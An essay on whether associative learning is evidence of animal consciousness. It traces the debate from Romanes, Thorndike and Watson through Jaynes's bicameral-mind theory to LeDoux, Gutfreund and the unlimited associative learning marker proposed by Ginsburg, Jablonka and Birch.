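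Yerkes did not apply his own objection consistently. Later in the paper he says that the mere ability to learn is common to all animals and indicates a low grade of consciousness. The first claim removes most of the support for the second. His signs of consciousness are also hard to add up because they aren't independent. He says the anemone's nervous specialisation would lead one to expect its varied reactions, so seeing both is weaker evidence than it appears. The method can also lead to generous estimates. Yerkes suggested that an ant, judged by its nervous system, senses, ability to learn and social life, might have a consciousness comparable in complexity to ours.

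### Single cells and quick learners

To show that even the simplest animals learn, Yerkes relied on the work of Herbert Jennings, an American zoologist who watched single-celled animals under the microscope. One was *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped cell that attaches itself to pond debris and sweeps food into its mouth with beating hairs. When Jennings let a stream of red carmine grains fall on it, the cell kept feeding at first, then bent to one side. If the grains kept coming, it briefly reversed the beat of its hairs, then contracted into its tube, and finally broke loose and swam away. If a *Stentor* that had contracted met the grains again when it came out, it contracted at once. It reacted differently to the same stimulus because of what had just happened to it.

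In a passage that Yerkes quotes, Jennings described this as trial and error passing into intelligence, but added that the intelligence lasted only a very short time. Nothing in the episode requires the cell to have linked one event with another. It still poses a problem for Romanes's wording of the learning test, because the cell had modified an old adjustment in accordance with its own experience. A follower of Romanes can grant the cell a mind, or can demand learning that lasts longer or involves association. Jennings was inclined to be generous, and thought that if an amoeba were as big as a dog, people who lived with it would readily credit it with pleasure, pain and hunger. He may well be right about how readily people attribute feelings, but that doesn't show that an amoeba has them. Researchers are again debating how much single cells really learn.

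Margaret Floy Washburn, who published a textbook of comparative psychology in 1908, emphasized the speed of learning. She thought consciousness was beyond reasonable doubt in animals that are built like us and learn quickly from experience. Below that level, it might exist in simpler and simpler forms, perhaps down to the lowest living things, and she said that we do not know where it begins. Yerkes had similarly said that if people insisted on a single criterion, he might accept speed of learning as a measure of how complex a mind is.

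Speed of learning handles the stomach and *Stentor* better than a test of whether learning occurs at all. But it is a poor measure of consciousness because it depends so much on the task. Honeybees often learn an odour from one pairing with sugar, which would put them level with the human in Yerkes's comparison, but it would be rash to conclude that they are more conscious than dogs. Washburn's requirement that the animal be built like us guards against that mistake, but it also means that the inference to consciousness rests in good part on similarity of structure.

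### What the early mazes were for

Jaynes was about half right when he claimed that psychologists first ran rats through mazes to trace the evolution of consciousness. If he were entirely right, a branch of experimental psychology would have grown out of the learning test.

Edward Thorndike's work supports Jaynes best. In experiments published in 1898, Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden boxes that they could open by pulling a loop or pressing a lever, with food visible outside. A cat would claw and squeeze at everything until it made the right movement by accident. With repetition, it stopped making the useless movements. One cat took 160 seconds to get out of a box the first time and less than ten seconds after about twenty trials. Thorndike also ran chicks through simple mazes built from books stood on end. He said the main purpose of studying animal minds was to trace the development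 of mental life and find the origin of human faculties, and he thought association was the key, which is very close to what Jaynes described.

Thorndike took it for granted that cats were conscious, and used the boxes to study what kind of mental process their learning was. Because the cats' escape times usually fell gradually, he concluded that they weren't reasoning, and he doubted that they were associating ideas. He thought that a sight had become connected with an impulse to act. He thus gave up the step from learning to ideas, on which the older argument depended, but he still supposed that a cat's life felt like something. He compared it to swimming, when a person feels the water and their own movements but hardly thinks about them.

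Willard Small, at Clark University in Massachusetts, built the first well-known rat maze around 1900, copying the plan of the hedge maze at Hampton Court because rats naturally run along burrows. He called his subject the mental processes of the rat. Like Thorndike, he assumed these existed, and he wanted to know which senses and what kind of memory the rats used. Blind rats learned the maze about as well as the others, so sight could not be essential.

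Yerkes, who had tested crayfish in a simple labyrinth, hoped to learn about consciousness from behaviour. But in 1905 he said that the evolution of activity had become his field's all-engrossing subject, and complained that too many scientists thought no other kind of description was possible. Washburn's book was entirely about animal minds, but she aimed more to compare them than to trace how one had developed from another.

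John Watson, the Johns Hopkins University psychologist who founded behaviourism, gave the most direct testimony. In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, Watson (1913) recalled that some textbooks placed the start of consciousness at the point where reflexes and instincts fail an animal and it has to form new habits. He admitted that such arguments had carried weight with him when he began to study behaviour, and he feared that many colleagues still thought that way. His 1903 doctoral research, which included maze experiments, was a study of the "psychical development" of rats. So Jaynes was right that experimenters connected learning with consciousness and hoped to learn how minds had evolved. But few of them seem to have used mazes to find out whether rats were conscious, since hardly any of them doubted it.

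### Watson's objection

By 1913 Watson thought the search for consciousness in animals was a waste of time. Psychologists would establish how fast an animal learned, what it responded to and how old habits affected new ones, but still feel that their work was unfinished until they had said something about the animal's experience. They then hedged by adding "if it has any consciousness". Watson replied that one could assume consciousness, or its absence, anywhere in the animal kingdom without changing the problems of behaviour or how experimenters tackled them. By contrast, experimenters have to test whether a rat learns faster with five trials a day than with one.

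Watson gave the example of an animal that finds food at one coloured light and punishment at another. A psychologist of the old school would ask whether the animal sees two colours, as we do, or two greys of different brightness. Watson asked whether it responds to the difference in wavelength or in intensity. Both would run the same control experiments, but those experiments can fully answer only Watson's question.

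This is a strong argument about method. It shows that research on learning doesn't need the learning test, and that such research has value even if it reveals nothing about experience. It also creates a problem for Yerkes, who had recommended his signs because they worked as guides to action. Watson could say that they guided nothing in the laboratory, though they might still matter elsewhere, for instance to someone deciding how to treat a crab.

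Watson's argument doesn't refute the claim that learning is evidence of consciousness. Experimenters can study learning without taking a view on what experience, if any, accompanies it, but learning may still be more common among creatures that feel. Watson gave no reason to think otherwise and chose to leave the matter alone. He said he did not know whether a world of pure experience would be left over once psychologists had explained behaviour, and that going further would lead into metaphysics.

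Romanes had allowed for something like Watson's point thirty years earlier. He wrote that an animal's actions might be exactly the same with or without consciousness, and that scientists would still have good reason to distinguish the actions that consciousness accompanied.

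## The case that learning is no evidence of consciousness

When Jaynes trained as a psychologist, behaviourism was strong in American laboratories, and most of his colleagues had followed Watson in dropping the question of animal consciousness. Jaynes wanted to answer it, and at first he relied on the learning test.

### From a mimosa to reptiles

Nautilus' *Consciousness Began When the Gods Stopped Speaking* (2015) recounts that Jaynes went to prison for three years during the Second World War for refusing to support the war effort. One spring he watched a worm in the prison yard and wondered what separated it from the earth and from himself. He left prison convinced that experiments on animals would help him understand how consciousness evolved.

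In *The Origin of Consciousness in the Breakdown of the Bicameral Mind*, Jaynes (1976) describes how he first tried to train a mimosa, a plant whose leaves droop when touched. He repeatedly shone an intense light on it and then touched a leaf where it joined the stem, hoping that the leaf would eventually droop at the light alone. After more than a thousand pairings it still did not. He had expected this, and concluded that the plant was not conscious.

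He then ran paramecia, which are single-celled pond creatures, one at a time through a T-shaped maze cut in wax. If a paramecium turned the wrong way, he gave it an electric shock that spun it round. Jaynes wondered what would happen to the learning, and to the consciousness, when a trained paramecium reproduced by splitting in two. He had a first hint of success, but later replications did not confirm it. Flatworms, earthworms, fish and reptiles did learn, and he believed he was charting the growth of consciousness by testing them.

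After several years he decided that this made no sense. When people introspect, he wrote, they do not find learning processes, and certainly not conditioning or maze running. He also thought that the word "experience" had misled him. He had reasoned that an animal that changes its behaviour because of its experience must be having an experience. The first "experience" means what has happened to the animal, and the second means something the animal feels. Things can happen to a pair of boots without the boots feeling anything. The learning test is supposed to get us from the first meaning to the second, but using one word for both hides the gap between them.

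Jaynes is right about the word, but that removes only one bad reason for accepting the test, and Romanes and Morgan had offered others. To show that learning is no evidence of consciousness, Jaynes needed examples of learning without consciousness.

### Learning that people do not notice

Julian Jaynes argued that much of what we do takes account of things we aren't conscious of, which he called reactivity. Someone absorbed in writing, for example, keeps hold of the pencil and follows the lines on the paper without thinking about either. Jaynes thought people overlook how much reactivity there is. We can't be conscious of the things we are not conscious of, so consciousness seems to fill the whole mind. He compared this to using a torch to search a dark room for something unlit. There is light wherever the torch points, so the whole room seems to be lit.

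The torch analogy explains how we could overestimate consciousness, but not by how much. For learning, Jaynes relied on published experiments, everyday examples and a few anecdotes. He sorted them into the learning of signals (Pavlovian conditioning), skills, and solutions to problems (instrumental conditioning). The table lists the main cases from his book and his 1983 lecture.

| Kind of learning | Case | What happened, according to Jaynes |
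|---|---|---|
| Signals | A light comes just before a puff of air to the eye, about ten times | People start to blink at the light and report nothing conscious about learning to do so. Deliberate blinking prevents the learning |
| Signals | Music plays during a delicious lunch | People later like the music slightly more and can't say why. If they know about the link beforehand, they don't learn it |
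| Signals | The hind leg of a beheaded cockroach | The leg can still acquire a conditioned response |
| Skills | Typing | Learners suddenly notice that they are already doing something in a new and better way |
| Skills | Tracing a shape seen in a mirror, or following a moving target | People do worse when experimenters ask them to be very conscious of their movements |
| Solutions | Greenspoon's experiment on spoken words | People say more plural nouns when a listener murmurs approval after each one, without realising it |
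| Solutions | Hefferline's experiment on a thumb muscle | People learn to stop an unpleasant noise with a twitch too small for them to feel |

Jaynes knew that some of this was disputed. He noted, for instance, that the result of Greenspoon's experiment might depend on how the experimenter questions people afterwards.

Jaynes also suggested an exercise in which you hold a coin in each hand, toss both so that they cross in the air, and catch each one in the opposite hand. He says in the book that this takes about a dozen tries to learn, and in the lecture that it takes fifteen to twenty. You may be conscious of wanting to succeed, of feeling silly as you pick the coins up off the floor, and of some pride when it works, but you are unlikely to be conscious of whatever adjusts your throws. Jaynes thought that a nineteenth-century psychologist would have described the learner as consciously picking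 out the good movements and choosing to repeat them. The exercise makes that description hard to believe.

But you see the coins and feel them land throughout the exercise, and perhaps you would not improve otherwise. The exercise shows that someone can learn without being conscious of how the learning works, which is different from learning without being conscious of anything. People also see a garden without being conscious of how their eyes and brains produce the view. The thumb-twitch experiment goes a little further, because the learners could not feel the movement they were learning to make, although they could hear the noise.

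The way habits form suggests an objection to Jaynes. A new driver has to think about every gear change and an experienced one doesn't, so learning seems to require consciousness, which then fades once the skill is learned. In his lecture, Jaynes replied that the driver's attention fades, not consciousness. By attention he meant the focusing of the senses on something, which he said need not be conscious. He pointed out that all animals that learn become quicker and smoother with practice, so we don't need consciousness to explain why a driver does.

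This is a fair answer if being conscious of the gear lever means reflecting on it. If it means that the lever feels like something under the driver's hand, Jaynes needs a reason to think that a person can focus their senses on a thing without experiencing it. The coin example doesn't provide one, because people watch the coins closely and presumably see them.

Jaynes draws both a weak and a strong conclusion from this evidence. At the end of his discussion of learning, he says only that we can conceive of human beings who learn and solve problems without being conscious. In the introduction, he says that the origin of learning and the origin of consciousness are "two utterly separate problems". The first claim is compatible with learning being good evidence of consciousness, just as smoke is good evidence of fire even though we can conceive of smoke without fire. The second needs more support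 than the experiments give, because all the people in them were conscious. Jaynes also accepts that consciousness helps people decide what to learn, make rules for learning it better and put parts of a task into words.

### Jaynes's sense of consciousness

The second claim is more reasonable given what Jaynes meant by consciousness. He defined it briefly as whatever we can introspect on, and at more length as "an analog 'I' narratizing in a functional mind-space".

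People describe thinking in words borrowed from the physical world, especially from sight. We "see" the answer to a problem, or "approach" it from another "viewpoint". Jaynes thought that by talking this way, people come to have an imaginary space, the mind-space, in which they seem to look at their thoughts. The analog "I" is the imagined self that moves around in this space, as the body moves around a room. To narratize is to fit events into a story with a before and an after. He thought children pick all this up as they learn to speak.

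Julian Jaynes believed that people first became conscious around 1000 BC in the Middle East. Before then, he thought, they had a "bicameral" mind, in which one half of the brain directed the other through hallucinated voices that people took for gods. He also considered a weaker theory that consciousness began much earlier, with language. On either theory, animals without language are not conscious.

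In this sense of the word, Jaynes is almost certainly right about learning. Modern people learn, but so do fish and flatworms, which have no language and therefore no mind-space. The likelihood ratio is then close to one, at least among animals with nervous systems. Failure to learn would still be strong evidence against consciousness, since a creature that learns nothing can't learn a language. Jaynes's conclusion about his mimosa therefore still holds after his change of mind, though for a different reason.

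The main reply to Jaynes is that the learning test addresses a different question from whether animals have a mind-space. Romanes wanted to know whether animals have minds at all, and people who apply the test today want to know whether a bee feels anything. A creature could have no inner story about itself and still be in pain. If so, Jaynes has shown that learning is no evidence of introspective consciousness, but he hasn't shown that it is no evidence of phenomenal consciousness.

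His introduction makes it difficult for him to answer that he never claimed otherwise. There he sets out to explain how "this subjective experience" could have evolved, and he includes in it colours, smells, toothaches and tickles, which are standard examples of phenomenal consciousness. But the definition he later gives of his term leaves out the toothache itself and covers only our ability to reflect on it. A theory of how people learned to tell stories about themselves may be true without explaining why a toothache hurts.

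### Block's criticism and the defence

The philosopher Ned Block reviewed Jaynes's book for the *Boston Globe* in *Was Man Really Unconscious for Centuries?* (1977). He thought Jaynes usually used "consciousness" to mean the ability to think, plan, want, hope and deceive. If people lacked that ability until about three thousand years ago, then those who built the pyramids and those who wrote Hammurabi's law code were automata, which Block plainly found hard to believe.

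Block's reading of Jaynes is partly unfair, because Jaynes argues for much of his first chapter that thinking and reasoning don't require consciousness. On that view, someone could work out how to build a pyramid without a mind-space. But Block could quote Jaynes saying that these people had no consciousness "in which to plan and devise", and it is hard to see how anyone could build a pyramid without planning it.

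Block also accused Jaynes of confusing consciousness with the concept of consciousness. Ancient texts might show that their writers had no concept of an inner life, but the writers could still have had an inner life, just as things fell to the ground long before anyone had a concept of gravity.

In an afterword added in 1990, Jaynes replied that in this case the concept and the thing are the same. He borrowed the point from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had noted that some things can't exist without their concepts. For example, people who swung sticks at balls without any idea of innings, outs or runs would not be playing baseball. Money and law depend on their concepts in a similar way.

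This reply works well for introspective consciousness as Jaynes defines it. If a mind-space comes from a way of talking, people can't have had one before they talked that way. The reply doesn't work for pains such as toothache, because babies feel pain without having a concept of it. So it works best for the narrow meaning of consciousness, where Jaynes has least to say about animal feeling.

Others have defended Jaynes. Marcel Kuijsten, who runs a society devoted to his work, told Nautilus that critics arrive with a fixed idea of what consciousness means and don't take the trouble to understand the argument. That is a fair complaint about reviewers who call the theory absurd without asking what it is a theory of. In *Greek Zombies*, Sleutels examines the intuitions behind the charge of absurdity from several theoretical standpoints, including realism and social constructivism. In philosophy,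 a zombie is a being that behaves as we do but has no experience. Sleutels concludes that the idea of ancient Greeks without consciousness deserves to be taken more seriously than it usually is. Even if the idea is coherent, though, it may not be likely.

Dennett thought the book contained many good ideas among "completely wild junk". He most valued the idea that human consciousness differs so much from a chimpanzee's that language must be part of the explanation. This wording implies that chimpanzees have some kind of consciousness, so one can agree with Dennett about language and still ask which animals feel anything.

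Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, called consciousness a "mongrel concept" and warned that conflating its meanings leads to bad arguments. He distinguished phenomenal from access consciousness, and Jaynes's introspective consciousness differs from both. A bee could use the sight of yellow to steer towards a flower, and the yellow could look like something to her, without her having anything like a mind-space.

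### Would white blood cells be conscious?

Jaynes did have one argument that bears on phenomenal consciousness more directly. At a conference, a philosopher stood up and told him, "I am perceiving you at this moment," and demanded to know whether Jaynes was denying that he was conscious of him. Jaynes thought that the man was really conscious of the point he was making. He blamed this sort of mistake on people who equate consciousness with perception, and tried to show where it would lead them:

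1. To perceive is to sense a stimulus and respond to it appropriately.
2. White blood cells sense bacteria and respond by devouring them.
3. So white blood cells perceive.
4. If perceiving were enough for consciousness, each of us would have about six thousand conscious beings in every cubic millimetre of blood.
5. That is absurd, so perceiving isn't enough for consciousness.

In the lecture, Jaynes gave the number as ten thousand. He reached it in stages, moving from animals in general to protozoa, then to a single-celled alga that responds to light, and finally to blood.

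The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on its first step, which defines perception so broadly that a smoke alarm perceives smoke. The philosopher at the conference presumably meant that he saw Jaynes, and he could deny that a white cell sees anything. He might say that seeing requires a nervous system, for instance, or a picture of the surroundings that the creature can use for more than one purpose. He would then have to explain why those things matter, but he wouldn't have to accept that white cells are conscious.

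Even if we accept the definition, it follows only that some perception is not conscious. A bee's perception could still be conscious.

The argument also fails against the learning test, because Romanes designed the test to exclude creatures that react in the same way every time. The immune system would have been a better example for Jaynes. Some white blood cells keep a lasting record of an infection, so the body responds faster to the same germ the second time. This fits Romanes's wording, since the system has modified an old adjustment as a result of its own history, yet hardly anyone thinks it is conscious. A defender of the test can answer that the immune system isn't an animal and doesn't learn by association. But then the test needs a narrower criterion than "learning from individual experience".

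### LeDoux on kinds of consciousness

Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist at New York University, reaches a similar difficulty from research on the brain. In *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks consciousness is* (2025), he argues that we can't say what consciousness is for, or which animals have it, until we say which kind of consciousness we mean.

LeDoux distinguishes creature consciousness, which is being alive, awake and responsive, from mental-state consciousness, which is being aware of one's own mental states. All animals have creature consciousness. He divides mental-state consciousness using a scheme from the psychologist Endel Tulving, who paired three kinds of awareness with three kinds of memory. He also suggests what each kind of awareness might be good for and which mammals might have it.

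| Kind | What it is like | Associated memory | Possible use | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anoetic | A tacit sense of oneself and the world in the moment, as in a gut feeling | Procedural: skills, habits and conditioning | More flexible foraging, mating and avoidance of danger | All mammals |
| Noetic | Explicit awareness of facts and concepts | Semantic: general knowledge | Predicting the results of actions | Primates |
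| Autonoetic | Explicit awareness of oneself as existing through time | Episodic: past events in one's life | Imagining one's own future | Humans |

The last column is based on anatomy. All mammals have certain areas on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and LeDoux suspects that these support anoetic consciousness in people. Primates also share areas on the outer side that seem to matter for noetic consciousness. He calls this speculation and says that at best it would show that an animal has what comes before consciousness in the human brain. He doesn't extend it beyond mammals, because the comparison with human brains gets weaker the more distantly related an animal is to us.

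His scheme counts against a simple learning test for consciousness. He defines procedural memory as non-conscious, and he includes in it learning to fear a signal, which depends on the amygdala, and learning to blink at one, which depends on the cerebellum. Most of the learning that Romanes or the young Jaynes would have accepted as a sign of mind is procedural in this sense.

Anoetic consciousness is an awkward case because it accompanies unconscious memory. LeDoux answers that anoetic states lack explicit content but still feel like something. They make your own body and thoughts seem familiar without your having to check. So a procedural memory isn't conscious, but a vague feeling may go with it.

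LeDoux also objects to inferring feelings from behaviour. When a rat is in danger, its heart speeds up and it freezes or runs. He argues that the circuits that control these responses are separate from the ones that produce the feeling of fear, and work in parallel with them. On his view, even if the rat feels afraid, the fear isn't why it freezes. It is natural to suppose otherwise, because people in danger often feel afraid. He would accept as evidence only behaviour that depends on conscious control. The best way to identify such behaviour is to ask people what they were aware of, and rats can't report this.

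Even if LeDoux is right about the circuits, freezing could still be evidence of fear, because two things can regularly occur together without either causing the other. A falling barometer doesn't cause a storm, but sailors were right to take notice of it. Whether freezing is useful evidence depends on how often it happens without fear, and LeDoux argues that we can check this only in people.

A more basic reply challenges LeDoux's definition of mental-state consciousness as awareness of one's own mental states. He treats Tulving's scheme as a version of higher-order theory, according to which a state becomes conscious when the brain represents it again at a higher level. Many people who think that bees feel pain reject that theory. They would say that a pain is conscious because it hurts, whether or not anything in the bee keeps track of it. LeDoux has not shown that they are wrong, so some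 of his caution about animals comes from a theory they don't share.

The same disagreement affects how many animals might have even anoetic consciousness, the simplest kind. According to LeDoux, the neuroscientists Jaak Panksepp and Marie Vandekerckhove think that old structures beneath the cortex are enough for it, while he thinks that areas of the cortex must also re-represent the activity of those structures. If Panksepp and Vandekerckhove are right, reptiles and fish are much better candidates for anoetic consciousness than they are under LeDoux's view. LeDoux notes that researchers have not studied its brain basis much, so no one can settle the question yet.

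### Gutfreund's agnosticism

LeDoux leaves room for progress, but Yoram Gutfreund, a neurobiologist at the Technion in Haifa, argues in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness* (2024) that science will never establish which animals are conscious. He makes his case by examining two of the best-known attempts to do so.

In 2020, Andreas Nieder and his colleagues published a study in which they trained crows to indicate whether they had seen a faint visual stimulus. After a delay, a coloured cue showed the bird which response meant yes and which meant no, so it could not prepare a movement in advance. The crows sometimes missed very faint stimuli, and sometimes indicated that they had seen one when there was none. The activity of certain neurons in the crow's brain predicted what the bird would indicate, even when the stimulus was the same. The researchers took this activity to be a trace of what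 the crow experienced.

Gutfreund praises the experiment but says the neurons' activity reflects a decision. Whenever an animal chooses differently after identical stimuli, something in its brain must differ, so if such a difference showed consciousness, every animal that makes choices would be conscious. He adds that other researchers had found similar activity in other species without claiming that it showed consciousness.

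The other experiment, which Ben-Haim and colleagues published in 2021, tested learning. Monkeys had to look at a target that appeared on the left or right of a screen, just after a square flashed on the opposite side. When the square stayed on for 400 milliseconds, the monkeys learned to use it and looked at the target faster than they did with no square. When it lasted only 17 milliseconds, it drew their attention to the wrong side and slowed them down. People given the same task showed the same pattern, and said they had seen the long flash but not the short one. The researchers inferred that the monkeys, too, had been conscious only of the long one.

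Gutfreund calls this reasoning circular. The question was whether an animal that responds like a human also has feelings like a human's, and the experiment shows only that the monkeys respond like humans. A monkey might learn to use the square only when it is easy to detect, and feel nothing in either case. He thinks the same problem arises whenever researchers infer consciousness from perception, planning, attention or learning. People overlook it, he suggests, because we naturally believe that creatures like us have feelings like ours. He considers this belief a sensible guide to how we should treat animals, but not a substitute for scientific reasoning.

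The argument uses people's reports to link a pattern of behaviour with conscious seeing, then extends that link to monkeys. This extrapolation may be weak, but calling it circular is too strong, because it doesn't assume its conclusion. The argument could also have failed. If the monkeys had used the 17-millisecond flash as they used the long one, their behaviour would not have matched people's.

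Gutfreund also says that the results are "equally consistent" with a monkey that is aware of nothing. Even if so, they can still be evidence of awareness, just as a fever makes influenza more likely although other illnesses also cause fevers. Sebo (2026), in *Everything and nothing is conscious*, describes a method that uses evidence in this way. Researchers identify behaviours and brain features that accompany conscious processing in people, look for them in animals, and treat each one they find as raising the probability of consciousness without proving it. Sebo also warns that this method is biased towards creatures whose consciousness would resemble ours.

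Gutfreund could answer that no one knows how much to raise the probability of consciousness, because we have no sample of creatures known to feel nothing. He is right, and no further experiment on monkeys or crows would provide one. But we have no such sample of people either, so his argument also applies to people, though he does not take it that far.

### Other people

Romanes had already pointed out that we infer other people's minds too. A friend's report that she saw a flash is behaviour, so Gutfreund's objection to the monkey experiment applies equally to it. Yet Gutfreund accepts that people are aware of stimuli they report seeing, and he needs to accept this to describe what the monkeys might lack.

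LeDoux says he treats people differently from other animals because all humans, barring a brain disorder, have brains with the same basic parts and capacities. So if he is conscious, he can be fairly confident that other people are too. This is a reasonable answer, and it makes language less important than it first appears, because we also think a baby who can't talk is conscious.

However, someone who holds that brains and behaviour provide no evidence at all can't give this answer. Like Romanes's analogy, it gets weaker as creatures become less like us, so anyone who accepts it for people should give it some weight for macaques and less for bees, which is close to what LeDoux does. To reject it altogether for macaques, Gutfreund would have to show that something changes completely between other animals and humans. Language is the obvious candidate, but he would then need a reason to think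 that feeling depends on language, which would commit him to a substantive theory of consciousness and mean giving up his agnosticism.

Jaynes did have such a theory. Dennett (1986), in *Julian Jaynes's Software Archeology*, quotes him as saying that we could never tell from a complete wiring diagram of every nervous system whether a brain "contained a consciousness like our own". Gutfreund could agree with that. But Jaynes thought we should start by working out what introspection is. He tied it to language, so he could look for it in the *Iliad*. This narrow definition gave him something to investigate but left him with little to say about pain.

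It is also difficult to hold both men's positions at once. Jaynes's clearest example of an unconscious learner was the leg of a beheaded cockroach, and he expected everyone to agree that it felt nothing. An agnostic who won't say that a monkey feels something has no better grounds for saying that the leg doesn't. A sceptic who accepts agnosticism therefore can't use animals, or parts of animals, as examples of learning without feeling. That leaves only the human experiments, which rely on people's reports that they were not conscious of something.

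## The case for one demanding kind of learning

Most of the sceptics' examples involve simple learning, such as learning to blink at a light. Simona Ginsburg, a neurobiologist, and Eva Jablonka, an evolutionary theorist, accept that an animal could learn this way without feeling anything. But they argue that any animal that has evolved the machinery for unlimited associative learning (UAL) has everything it needs to be conscious. They take the form of this argument from research on the origin of life.

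### A marker for life

Biologists have no agreed definition of life. According to *Consciousness* (Jablonka and Ginsburg, 2025), the chemist Tibor Gánti avoided this problem by listing eight things that a minimal living system does. It keeps a boundary around itself, metabolises, stays stable, stores information, regulates its interior, grows, reproduces and dies. Most scientists would accept that these together are enough for life, however they define it. Gánti then designed the chemoton, a model of a simple system that does all eight. One set of chemical reactions provides its metabolism, another builds its membrane and a third carries information, and the three work only in combination.

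Gánti also wanted a single sign that all eight capacities were present. He chose unlimited heredity, the capacity to found lineages that can keep varying in open-ended ways. DNA provides it. The number of possible sequences for a stretch of DNA only 1,000 letters long has 603 digits, so no real lineage could contain more than a tiny fraction of them. A molecule this long would soon fall apart in a soup of chemicals without a metabolism and a membrane to maintain it, so unlimited heredity shows that life is present.

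Birch and colleagues' claim is about the original, evolved form of a trait. If that form requires everything on the list, the trait is a transition marker, and finding it shows that the transition is complete. Viruses have unlimited heredity, though many biologists don't think they are alive. Birch and colleagues argue that viruses are not a counterexample, because they can copy themselves only inside living hosts and so could not exist without living things. They say much the same about machines that learn, which conscious engineers had to build.

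### Eight hallmarks of consciousness

Researchers disagree about what consciousness is at least as much as biologists disagree about what life is. Birch and colleagues think most of these researchers would still accept that a living animal is conscious if it has all eight capacities on a list of hallmarks. Each hallmark has some sign by which an experimenter might detect it.

| Hallmark | What it means | Possible sign |
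|---|---|---|
| Binding | Features go together as one object: a blue box, not blueness and boxness | Telling complex patterns apart |
| Global accessibility | Information from the senses, memory and evaluation comes together and goes back out to all of them | Learning about patterns that combine several senses |
| Selective attention | Some stimuli stand out and others fade into the background | Learning worsens under distraction |
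| Intentionality | The animal represents the world and its own body | Acting for the sake of a goal that it represents |
| Integration over time | Information outlasts the instant in which it arrives | Trace conditioning |
| Flexible values | The worth of a thing can change, and the animal can weigh one need against another | Second-order conditioning; relearning when the good and bad options swap |
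| Agency and embodiment | The animal has a body and selects what to do with it | Exploring by moving, sensing and moving again |
| Self–other distinction | The animal separates the effects of its own movements from other events | In people, a stroke that damages the brain's model of the body can make them disown a limb |

The argument doesn't require any of these to be necessary for consciousness. Even a panpsychist, who thinks that all matter has some experience, could accept that the whole list is sufficient while thinking that far less would be enough. A longer list is more likely to be sufficient, but it is also harder to find one trait that requires everything on it. Language might qualify, but a useful marker has to occur in many animals, and language would show only that consciousness is at least as old as talking humans, which nobody doubts.

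### The five features of unlimited associative learning

In the 2020 version, UAL is associative learning with five features. First, the animal can learn about compound stimuli, such as a black and yellow thing that buzzes and has a certain smell. Bronfman and colleagues describe a strict test in which an experimenter follows a light with something unpleasant, does the same with a tone, but follows the light and tone together with food. An animal that only added up what it knew about the two would avoid the pair more strongly than either alone. To approach the pair, it must treat the combination as a separate stimulus with its own meaning.

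The stimulus can also be novel, which means that it triggers no reflex and that the animal has not already linked it with anything important. A pattern of yellow spots on blue petals might qualify. This condition excludes some learning in the sea slug *Aplysia*. *The Transition to Experiencing* (Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2007) describes a standard experiment in which a light tap on the slug's siphon, the spout through which it expels water, makes it pull the siphon in slightly. After several taps paired with shocks to the tail, the same tap makes it pull the siphon in much more. The slug has learned only to strengthen a reflex that the tap already triggered.

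The third feature is second-order conditioning. Suppose a dog learns that a bell means food, and then that a light means the bell is coming. If the dog salivates at the light, which has never come with food, it has built one association on another, and it could build longer chains.

Trace conditioning, the fourth feature, requires an animal to link two events separated by a gap in time. A rat might hear a tone and then, after several seconds of silence, feel a shock. To connect the two, its brain must retain something of the tone after the sound has stopped.

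Finally, the animal can quickly change the value it gives to a stimulus or an action. A patch of berries that was worth visiting yesterday isn't today if a predator has settled beside it. An animal with this ability soon stops going there, whereas one that can only strengthen old habits might keep going back.

Learning is "unlimited" when there are far more possible associations than the animal could form in a lifetime, even if there are some things it can't learn. An animal that can distinguish ten colours, ten shapes, ten smells and ten sounds could in principle meet 10,000 compounds of one colour, shape, smell and sound. Since any of these compounds might predict any other, there are about 100 million possible links.

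Birch and colleagues claim that the five features form a natural cluster, meaning that they depend on one another in practice, though not logically. An animal that recognises a predator from a rustle and a stripe has to fill in the rest of the pattern. If it then learns that something else predicts the rustle, that is a kind of second-order conditioning. Comparing two patterns requires keeping one in mind while inspecting the other, and this sort of memory also helps the animal connect events separated in time. These abilities would be of little use to an animal that couldn't revise its values when conditions changed.

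### From the learning to the machinery

The next step is to show that UAL requires all eight hallmarks. Learning about compounds requires binding to join the features and selective attention to pick the pattern out from its background. If the features come through different senses, the information must also be brought together, which requires some global accessibility. To store a link, the brain needs something that stands for the stimulus, which provides the intentionality. Trace conditioning and long chains of associations need integration over time.

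An animal has to work out the value of an unfamiliar pattern from what follows it and from the state of its own body, because natural selection cannot have fixed that value in advance. Water, for example, is worth much more to a thirsty animal than to one that has just drunk. Bronfman and colleagues add that an animal with unlimited associative learning (UAL) needs a dedicated memory for whole patterns, which lets its brain compare what it expects with what arrives and learn from the difference.

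The last two hallmarks come from learning about actions. To learn what its actions bring about, an animal must be able to select them, have a body to carry them out, and know which changes it has caused. When an animal turns its head, the image sweeps across its eyes much as it would if the world had moved. Bronfman and colleagues say that worms and sea slugs solve this problem simply, by using a copy of each movement command to suppress the reflex the movement would otherwise set off. But an animal with many varied movements needs a model of its own body that it can update.

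These links are plausible, and some are nearly true by definition. Trace conditioning is both one of the five features of UAL and the main sign of integration over time, so it isn't surprising that an animal with UAL also integrates over time. This makes it easy to show that UAL requires the hallmarks, but the argument then depends more on the claim that the hallmarks suffice for consciousness.

Birch and colleagues argue that UAL requires "some basic form" of each of the eight hallmarks. But researchers who agree that the eight are enough for consciousness may be thinking of the rich forms found in mammals. They could consistently accept that a bee has a basic form of all eight and still doubt that she feels anything. To answer them, someone would have to show that the basic forms are enough too.

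### How the marker has changed

In 2007 Ginsburg and Jablonka set a much lower threshold for basic consciousness, taking associative learning in general as its mark. They noted that researchers had found such learning in nematodes, flatworms and annelids as well as in insects and vertebrates. They reasoned that evolution can't fix the value of a new association beforehand, so the animal needs an inner evaluator. They proposed that whole-brain states, shaped by the animal's past, act as this evaluator, and identified these states with feelings.

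By 2016 Bronfman and colleagues no longer counted simple associative learning as evidence of consciousness. An animal had to learn about compound and novel stimuli and show second-order conditioning, which ruled out *Aplysia* and the nematode *C. elegans*. The worm can link separate features with a reward, but no one had shown that it could learn about a combination of features as a whole. Birch reports that Ginsburg and Jablonka's 2019 book, *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul*, kept the same three requirements. The 2020 paper added trace conditioning and rewritable values. In 2025 Jablonka and Ginsburg reduced the five capacities to four by merging compound and novel stimuli. They also widened second-order conditioning to include other ways of building on earlier learning, such as generalising and categorising.

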